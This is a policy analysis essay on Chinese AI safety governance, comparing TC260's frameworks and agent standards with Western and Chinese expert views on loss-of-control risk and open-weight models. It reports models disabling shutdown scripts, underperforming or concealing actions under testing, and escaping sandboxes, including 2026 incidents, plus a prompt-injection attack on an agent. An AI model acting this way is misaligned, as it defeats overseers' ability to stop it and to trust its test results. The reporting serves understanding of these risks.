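Technical standards attract less attention than summits but affect companies more directly. TC260, formally the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, turns broad requirements into instructions that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

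On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, and made Zhou Bowen its chair. A group for emerging technologies had previously handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

As chair, Zhou can influence what WG9 works on, but he shares the leadership with four vice-chairs, who come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates information security. The priorities TC260 announced on 4 April reflect this mixture: classification of AI applications by risk, assessment of organisations' security maturity, human-like companion services, agents, safety guardrails and data protection. Loss of control could come under agents or guardrails,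 but biological weapons have no obvious place in the list.

Drafting involves far more officials and engineers than professors. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI, lists 22 organisations among its drafters, including technical centres under several ministries, two state banks, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and Ant Group, but no university. One of the 22, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, appears to be the legal entity behind Shanghai AI Laboratory. Scholars at a laboratory like Zhou's therefore have a route into drafting that those in university departments often lack.

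AI agents became an urgent concern early in 2026 because of OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. The industry ministry issued a warning through its database of software flaws on 5 February. In March the national cyber emergency team described how attackers could hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into leaking data. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy also says users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

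A company's agent might delete customer records because it mistakes them for duplicates. Under the policy, the developer should have given the company the means to notice the deletions, stop the agent, prevent it from continuing and restore the records. This is loss of control in the modest sense that the agent does something nobody authorised. The same tools would help against an agent that resisted its operators, but only if they still worked when the agent had reason to avoid them.

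TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agents. The report identifies 11 security threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are familiar, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The planned national standard for agent safety would go further because it would be mandatory. Companies can decline to follow a voluntary standard, although a regulator may still ask why. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia AI has joined WG9, so he is not entirely an outside observer. The standard's effect on catastrophic risk will depend on what it tests. A requirement to keep logs would be easy to meet, but it would be much harder to prove that operators can stop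 an agent during a long task, even if it has copied itself elsewhere.

### Loss of control in the three Frameworks

TC260's best-known document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has issued every September since 2024. Each version has a passage on loss of control.

| Version | What it contains about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Nobody can rule out that it would compete with people for control. |
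| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle. |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have already resisted shutdown, hidden what they can do and broken into outside systems. AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement. |

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) is the source for the wording of the first two versions, which both place loss of control in the future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still treats a complete escape from human control as a possibility, but it counts the behaviour that might lead to it among the ordinary faults of present models.

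A box in version 3.0 describes three kinds of case, which the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models changed or disabled their shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. A third group used flaws in a test environment to escape and break into real systems, in order to improve their scores. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and their test results harder to trust.

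The drafters ask in the preface whether AI's speed and direction will "exceed human prediction and control". They also want research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, but they call promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The Framework is not compulsory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to serve as a benchmark for regulators, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

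Senior officials were using similar language by the time version 3.0 came out. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi urged attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration said on 1 September that an "extreme loss-of-control risk" had emerged. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September. The next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about warnings from American researchers and called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

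### Whether academics caused the change

The dates are consistent with academic influence. Huang and his co-authors described the danger in 2021, and the scientists who agreed on the Beijing red lines showed them to senior officials in March 2024. Six months later, the first Framework warned of AI that copies itself and seeks power, both of which the red lines forbid.

Version 1.0 includes self-awareness, which is absent from the Beijing red lines but prominent in the work of Huang and Zhang Bo. Its drafters had therefore probably read or heard Chinese views on AI risk as well as translated Western ones.

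Other phrases also recur across official texts. "Always under human control" appeared in the 2021 norms from Xue's committee, then in Xi's speech and in version 3.0. Xi's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks are categories from the Framework. According to Wen, version 2.0 introduced the "derivative" category in 2025, so Xi was using a technical committee's term within a year. Wording also passes from the leadership to the committee. Version 3.0 repeats almost exactly the Politburo's 2025 formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response. The concern in its preface about AI outrunning human prediction and control closely resembles what Zheng told WAIC in July 2025.

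Still, the earlier text may not have influenced the later one, because the professors and the drafters may both have been drawing on the same international discussion. By 2024, self-replication and power seeking were standard topics in Western safety research, which officials could read for themselves. In November 2023, China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI.

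Proof would require knowing who wrote the passages, and official accounts are vague about that. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, credits version 2.0 to the government together with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two of the organisations involved, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, while OhmyNews counts 26 institutes, universities and companies. Zhou's working group was formed in March 2026, so it could not have influenced the first two versions.

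The clearest link to a named researcher dates from after version 2.0 was published. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the document in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, and called its emphasis on human control a "major leap". China Daily reports that Wang described the aim as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The regulator evidently trusted a researcher from Zhou's laboratory to interpret the document, which is a sign of standing but does not show that the laboratory wrote any of the text.

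Other causes are also plausible. Diplomacy was one from the start, because TC260 wrote version 1.0 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Bureaucratic interest may be another. Geopolitechs argues that the Cyberspace Administration uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. Fear of American models is a third. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

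Most of what is new in version 3.0 is probably a response to incidents. Its examples come from reported behaviour, and Wang Lihong also argued from recent events. Regulators would have had to respond when models began breaking out of test environments even if no professor had ever spoken about loss of control. But without the scholars' warnings, they might have treated each case as a separate security flaw instead of an early sign of a larger problem.

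Academic influence therefore looks strongest in 2024, when there had been few incidents and the passage described a danger that only specialists discussed. By 2026, officials were responding in large part to events. Scholars have also influenced how officials describe the danger much more than what companies must do about it. When regulators finalised their rules on AI companions in April 2026, they dropped a requirement for a human to take over if a user seemed suicidal, and asked for "necessary intervention measures" instead. AI Safety in China describes this as one of several changes that make compliance easier for industry. If companies can soften a duty to protect users in immediate danger, scholars will find it hard to get costly duties imposed for a danger that has not yet arrived.

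### Political stability first

Chen's September 2026 essay in the magazine *China Cyberspace* supports the sceptical view that talk of control is really about the Party's control. He ranks deepfakes and influence operations above cyberattacks and calls them a threat to political security. He writes that "hostile forces" use them to wage "cognitive warfare" against China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). His other four risks are leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies over technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare, and his remedies begin with the Party's leadership.

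The Framework covers some of the same topics. OhmyNews points out that version 3.0 includes threats to ideological security and cognitive warfare, which American documents on AI risk leave out. Version 3.0 also classes supply cuts caused by foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks. A foreign reader who sees only the passage on loss of control would misunderstand the document as a whole.

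Government bodies also emphasize different risks from the same product. When OpenClaw spread, the national cyber emergency team warned mainly about hijacking and data leaks. Chen's ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's nickname, and warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

Chen's job partly explains this. A minister of state security can be expected to put hostile forces first, just as Wang Lihong, who works on network security, put technical faults and uncontrolled models ahead of harmful content. The two concerns are also compatible, since a party that wants to control everything important in the country has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

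The reply is convincing about motives but less so about testing. A model can refuse every question about Chinese politics and still help someone make a pathogen, or copy itself to another server when its operator tries to switch it off. Developers in China have had to assess their models for political content since 2023. CAICT, one of CnAISDA's members, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark only in February 2026. The first results it published that year covered agents on phones and other devices, and *AI Safety in China #26* reported that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the other risks.

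## Chinese and Western researchers on how great and how near the danger is

Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks that experts in China and the United States largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Tse's organisation works to bring the two groups together, so he has some interest in finding agreement. CAICT's late start on testing for deception, however, might suggest that Chinese researchers fear loss of control less than Western ones do.

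"Western safety researchers" usually means people like Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, together with safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do not represent Western computer science as a whole. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics based in the United States, describe AI as "normal technology". Comparing Bengio with an engineer at a Chinese start-up will therefore show a large gap, but so will comparing him with LeCun.

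### What both groups have signed or written

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign it.

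"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, is much more specific. Four of its 25 authors worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The others included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The group wrote that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that the worst outcomes include human extinction. They also wanted readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. This goes well beyond Xue's remarks on Capitol Hill, which were mostly about institutions.

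The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), involved more people but commits them to less. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Hinton and Russell were Senior Advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group. China nominated a member of the expert panel, but the United States is not listed as a nominating country. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no Chinese company. Narayanan was also a Senior Adviser and Kapoor helped with the writing, so being named in the report does not show that someone is alarmed about AI. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

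The contributors agree on a description of the evidence. For example, the report finds that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which supports Yao's warning about deception. The report does not predict whether progress will slow, continue or speed up dramatically by 2030.

Zhang Ya-Qin had a part in all three texts and Yao in two. The texts therefore show that a few leading scientists agree, but they are weak evidence of what the thousands of Chinese researchers who have signed nothing think.

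### Putting a number on the danger

Western researchers often state the danger as a percentage, which they call "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun's figure of effectively zero with computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Chinese scientists rarely give a percentage. The best-known warnings from Yao, Zeng and Huang do not include one, and the closest equivalent is Zhang Ya-Qin's "medium" rating for the misuse of AI with weapons.

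One reason may be that official Chinese risk assessment uses grades, as in CAICT's ranking from high to low, while Western safety research developed alongside forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to estimate the odds of future events. A professor who advises the government also has something to lose by publishing a number that could become a headline. Neither reason implies that Chinese scientists think the probability is lower.

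Western estimates depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He objected that many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

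For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked a different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% alignment and control. Deliberate malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. The team sees these results as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is happening now.

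The London survey ran in June and July 2024, well before agents began breaking out of test environments. It was available only in English, and 4,260 researchers answered, a response rate of under 8%. About 8% of those who named a country worked in China, or roughly 300 people. The 3% figure combines all countries, so it does not show whether those 300 were less worried than the rest.

### The survey of 272 experts

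The University of Queensland and MIT ran a more detailed survey in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

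They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
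| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the survey, an event was "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, about a thousandth of annual world output. A sufficiently expensive cyberattack could therefore count even if nobody died. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which makes the result sound deadlier than it is. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

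The experts may also be more worried than their colleagues. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records.

The published figures don't show how many of the 272 experts were Chinese. Of the 211 who gave a region, 17 were in Asia and 167 were in North America or Europe. Many of the experts became co-authors, and the author list includes two people from Tsinghua and three from Concordia AI, including Tse. Even if all 17 respondents in Asia had been Chinese, they would have had little effect on the averages, so the survey is evidence of what a mostly Western group of specialists thinks.

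One of its authors, Neil Thompson of MIT, said that mature industries such as nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Zhang Hongjiang and others in China also compare AI with nuclear power, but they use nuclear power as a model for managing AI. These comparisons can both be right, because regulation has made reactors acceptably safe and nobody has yet regulated AI to that standard.

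### How soon

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an old survey, shows the clearest split between Chinese and American researchers. Its 352 respondents, who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years (about 2044) among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years (about 2092) among those who had taken it in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates had since moved abroad, so the split reflects where people grew up more than where they worked. Across all respondents, the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was 5%.

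A later Chinese survey produced more distant dates. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a loose term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li (2024) report in *Survey* that 76% thought strong AI was possible, though most did not expect it before 2050. They also report that around 90% expected it only after 2120. That would make "not before 2050" a strange summary, so the later date may be a misunderstanding.

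Statements by prominent individuals do not show a consistent gap either. In 2024, Huang forecast that AI would match everything people can do within twenty years. The American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie made a similar forecast at BAAI's annual conference on 12 June 2026, predicting that machines would be "doing everything" by 2050 or earlier (Liu Sitong, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*).

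The two groups seem to differ more over how the last steps to artificial general intelligence will happen. Many Western safety researchers fear an intelligence explosion, in which software improves software so quickly that people cannot keep up. Chinese scientists increasingly regard self-improvement as a promising route too, but they usually do not picture a rapid explosion driven by software alone, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. China's shortage of chips may encourage that view, since laboratories that wait months for hardware have little reason to expect such rapid improvement.

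This affects how near the danger seems even when researchers agree on the dates. Suppose a Chinese and an American researcher both expect human-level AI in 2035, but the Chinese researcher thinks the next stage will take ten years and the American thinks it will take ten months. The Chinese researcher would expect to have time to study the first dangerous systems and correct them, while the American would think the safety work has to be finished before 2035. Zheng Nanning's warning about AI that takes charge of its own training is closer to the American's view, and *Qiushi* has since written about an intelligence explosion, so the difference may be shrinking.

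### Wrong goals or weak supervision

Bengio treats misaligned goals as central to the danger. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his remarks at a United Nations meeting in September 2026, where he listed three conditions for a serious danger: a system has a goal that people did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue the goal, and its surroundings let it act. He said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AI systems will almost certainly be "smart enough to go through our defenses". He added that a system need not defeat any technical defence if it can persuade a person to help it.

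Among the Chinese scientists, Zeng comes closest to this argument, because he also starts from small differences between a system's goals and human values. The others rely on it less. Yao mainly argues that nobody can prove how a model will behave. Zhang Ya-Qin worries about agents failing while connected to a power grid, and Zheng worries about competitors giving up supervision for speed.

All of these could end in the same disaster, but they differ in what makes it likely. If the main problem is a faulty agent with too much access, the danger depends on where people use AI, and a country that keeps agents away from its power stations is reasonably safe. If it is a system with the wrong goals, the danger grows with capability, and restricting access only delays it because a more capable system will look for a way around the restriction.

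Zeng, the leading Chinese voice, is more pessimistic than Bengio, the leading Western one, about whether advanced AI can be made safe. Bengio told the same meeting that alignment is solvable, and he runs a nonprofit, LawZero, that is working on AI without goals of its own. Zeng says there is no scientific evidence that anyone can keep a superintelligence safe enough.

### What counts as a catastrophe

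Tse's point about ranking is easier to see in lists of risks than in speeches. Saeri and colleagues counted the worldwide collapse of democracy, "authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state as catastrophic outcomes, on the same level as a million deaths. When each expert chose three top concerns, concentration of power came second, with 23.5%, after weapons and cyberattacks. Chinese official lists include no similar risks. In Chen Yixin's essay, the political danger is that hostile forces will use AI to weaken the Party's rule. A Chinese professor could hardly argue in public that AI might make the Party too strong.

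Private opinion may be different. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University through online forums open only to students there. When asked which risks from AI concerned them most, the students most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first (27%), followed by existential risk. This result is more striking because the students had to give an account name to receive a small payment, so they had some reason to be careful.

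Both sides worry about false information and its effects on society, which was among the five most severe risks in the Queensland survey. Western experts describe the harm as damage to democracy and to people's shared picture of reality, while Chinese officials describe it as damage to stability, but both descriptions would cover a deepfake that starts a riot.

Chinese scientists and officials also place a different emphasis on development, often treating falling behind as a danger in itself. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that every country's definition of the risk also serves its interests. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies indispensable to any solution, Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its experience as a regulator, and China's phrase "global public good" challenges Western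 dominance. The same applies to companies and academic disciplines. Dong's argument is a useful warning about motives, but a danger that is convenient to talk about can still be real. The argument also fits Zeng badly, since his warnings of extinction serve no obvious Chinese commercial interest.

China's emphasis on development does not mean that it is racing ahead regardless of risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Tse, points out that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration had made them available. A country that put building the most powerful AI above everything else would presumably have bought every chip on offer. But Beijing may have wanted to depend less on an American supplier, which would not be evidence of concern about safety. Gabriel Wagner, also of Concordia AI, thinks the Chinese government has more in common with Anthropic's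 chief executive, Dario Amodei, than people assume, according to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*. He and Tse work for the same organisation, so their agreement counts as one opinion.

### Testing the cultural explanation

Some press accounts attribute the difference in tone to culture. Liang Fang, for example, says that Chinese people see technology as a companion, while Westerners grow up with *Frankenstein*. If culture were the main cause, Chinese people should be calmer about AI than Westerners who know as much about it.

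The student survey appears to support this. Of the students, 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In an American poll with similar wording, 44% of adults considered such a threat very or somewhat likely. Other international polling has found the same pattern. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans.

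But students at China's two best universities are probably closer in education and prospects to AI researchers than to the average American adult, and their views differ little from those of Western researchers. About 7% of the students thought that AI would do more harm than good, while 9% of the mostly Western researchers in the London survey, and 28% of the British public, thought that its risks outweighed its benefits. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that familiarity with AI, or the expectation of a career in it, explains a good part of the optimism.

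Two other results further weaken the cultural explanation. The Chinese students ranked AI low among possible causes of human extinction, but American adults also ranked it last when asked a nearly identical question. And China's optimism resembles that of other developing countries, many of which have quite different traditions. People who have seen new technology make their families richer have a reason to like it that doesn't depend on traditional stories.

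The students were optimistic, but about 85% also wanted the government to regulate AI. The article's summary puts the figure at 31%, which may count only those who agreed strongly. This answer is less reliable than the others because it matches government policy and students may have known what was expected of them.

Culture may still influence how scientists phrase a warning and how an audience receives it, but differences in income, occupation and political freedom explain what Chinese experts believe better than culture does.

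### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident gave Chinese and Western researchers an actual case to argue about, after years of arguing about systems that did not yet exist. Channel NewsAsia reports that Hugging Face then investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful.

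Bengio reads that summer's events as evidence for his main argument. He told the UN meeting that autonomous systems had pursued "goals that we didn't choose", often against instructions. Haoliang Xu, a UN official at the same meeting, treated such intrusions as a legal matter. He said that if a person broke into a government computer, nobody would excuse it as unexpected behaviour, and that someone should be held accountable when an agent does the same. Xu's view resembles Zhang Ya-Qin's demand for a responsible party behind every agent.

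The best-documented Chinese readings come from officials and standards drafters rather than professors. Wang Lihong cited frontier models that attack real systems as an urgent reason for vigilance. Framework 3.0 describes models that escaped to improve their test scores. This is a misaligned goal in a modest sense, since the testers wanted an honest result and the models pursued a high score. It is also an ordinary security failure, because the test environment had a vulnerability.

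The intrusion is a single escape, compatible with both Bengio's prediction and the view that engineering will suffice, because it doesn't show what would have happened with a better container. Nor does it show that people had lost the ability to switch the agents off. There will be a good case for the engineering view if a well-built container reliably holds the next few generations of models, but Bengio's prediction will look right if each generation finds a new way out.

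In the August incident, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox during a test. Accounts differ on who was responsible for the test. Channel NewsAsia refers to a sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke's account credits the finding to the American company Frontier Security. The most likely explanation is that the company ran the test with the institute's software, which is freely available and which Shanghai AI Laboratory also uses, but neither account confirms this. Moonshot did not comment.

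The OpenAI agents reached another company's real systems, whereas the published accounts of Kimi K3 describe only a breach of the test's own limits, which is less serious. The month between the incidents is therefore not evidence that Chinese models are only a month behind. Comparing the models would require running the same containment test on both.

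## Disagreements over open models and slowing down

On remedies, Chinese and Western safety advocates differ most over whether developers should publish their models' weights and whether they should slow down. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in because guardrails prevented American models from helping. This is a strong example for supporters of open models, though an attacker could have downloaded the same model.

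The division doesn't follow nationality closely. Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, but Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement asking developers to delay some releases. On the American side, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build more and safer open-weight models.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

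A hospital that downloads an open model can run it on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Its engineers can test the exact version they use, and the developer cannot suddenly change or withdraw it. Chinese developers tell security teams that they can inspect an open model and adapt it for defensive work, according to Channel NewsAsia. Safety researchers can also retrain an open model to see how its behaviour changes.

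"Inspect" is slightly too strong a word. A researcher with the weights can run more kinds of test than an ordinary customer can, but may still miss a fault, and nobody can read a model's intentions from its parameters.

Access matters at least as much to the Chinese case. A country without a frontier laboratory has to build on somebody else's model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither country is poor, and the argument is stronger for countries that are. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China has made closing the "intelligence gap" for developing countries a purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization,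 which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July.

A model with free weights can still be expensive to run. Even compressed versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 need substantial hardware, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Many users in poorer countries will therefore rent the model from a cloud company, which can cut them off much as OpenAI could.

The companies also have commercial reasons for openness. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so developers depend increasingly on revenue from abroad, where open weights attract users. Graylin and colleagues report that in July the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its own closed for business reasons. Graylin concludes that commerce explains the openness better than politics does.

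### Weights that nobody can recall

The case against open models is that a developer cannot undo a release and users can retrain the model to get around its safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. If a closed model can write dangerous attack code in January, its developer's identity checks may keep that ability from criminals only until the summer. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the institute told defenders they had a short window to prepare. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. The institute also found a larger gap outside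 its narrow hacking tasks, so a longer attack might still be beyond an open model that does well on individual steps.

A supporter of open weights can use the same estimate to argue in their favor. If closed models reach a capability first, defenders have some months to use them to find and repair flaws before attackers can use an unrestricted model. This works for software that someone maintains, but it does much less for a hospital's ten-year-old equipment and very little against biological weapons.

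There is little evidence on attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploitation tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Lawfare drew a less reassuring conclusion from the joint evaluation, that Kimi K3 roughly matched the best American models of six months earlier. In August, the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so this report alone is not evidence against open weights.

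Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle the dispute. One is a controlled trial in which novices attack the same simulated network, half using an open model stripped of its safeguards and half using the best closed model as its developer sells it. If both groups did about equally well, publishing the weights would add little danger. The other is a record of serious attacks and successful defences that shows which model was used in each and whether a closed model would have refused. The record would be harder to produce than the trial, especially for attacks that used open models.

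On 30 September, Concordia AI published Gabriel Wagner's analysis "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", which examines how China weighs the risks and benefits. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and works with Z.ai and DeepSeek, so its willingness to ask the question this directly suggests that the subject is open to debate in China.

### What Chinese developers do before a release

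Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor compares 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, it combines tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards into a risk index, so a capable model with good safeguards can score better than a weaker one with none. Companies also assess themselves, but *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* notes that they do not use a common standard.

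The edition for the third quarter of 2025 found that risk had risen sharply in all four fields over the previous year. In 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards had improved against misuse but not against loss of control. Then, in August, it reported the severalfold rise in its indices. It had launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, so the new tests could account for some of that rise, unless Concordia also used them to rescore the older models. The index is also a worse guide to open-weight models than the capability results alone, because users can remove the safeguards that improved the score.

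Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the most closely watched case. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected security partners would have access to the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledges in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The scores below are Z.ai's own.

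| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploitation tasks, six hours each) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

The new model matched OpenAI's at finding flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them, which is the more dangerous skill. However, it more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores through additional training alone, using the same base model. Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find flaws, and its skill at exploiting them apparently grew as a side effect.

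Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later, as promised. The licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, but only law-abiding cloud providers will comply. Z.ai conceded in August that it could not control how people used the model once it was public.

Tang Jie, the company's founder, signed the Venice statement on early-warning thresholds, so the release also shows how a signatory behaves under commercial pressure. He did more than most, but a two-week delay still seems short, given that volunteers maintain much open-source software and Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Waiting until the main projects had repaired their critical flaws would have protected users better than waiting until a fixed date.

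Moonshot tried to change the model itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The London signatories recommend similar filtering for biology. The small drop suggests that a model good at programming can work out much of hacking without studying examples, and 81% is still far above its predecessor's 33%. An independent laboratory could retrain the published model on the missing material and measure how much computing power it takes to recover the lost points. If an afternoon of retraining is enough, filtering cyberattack data provides little protection.

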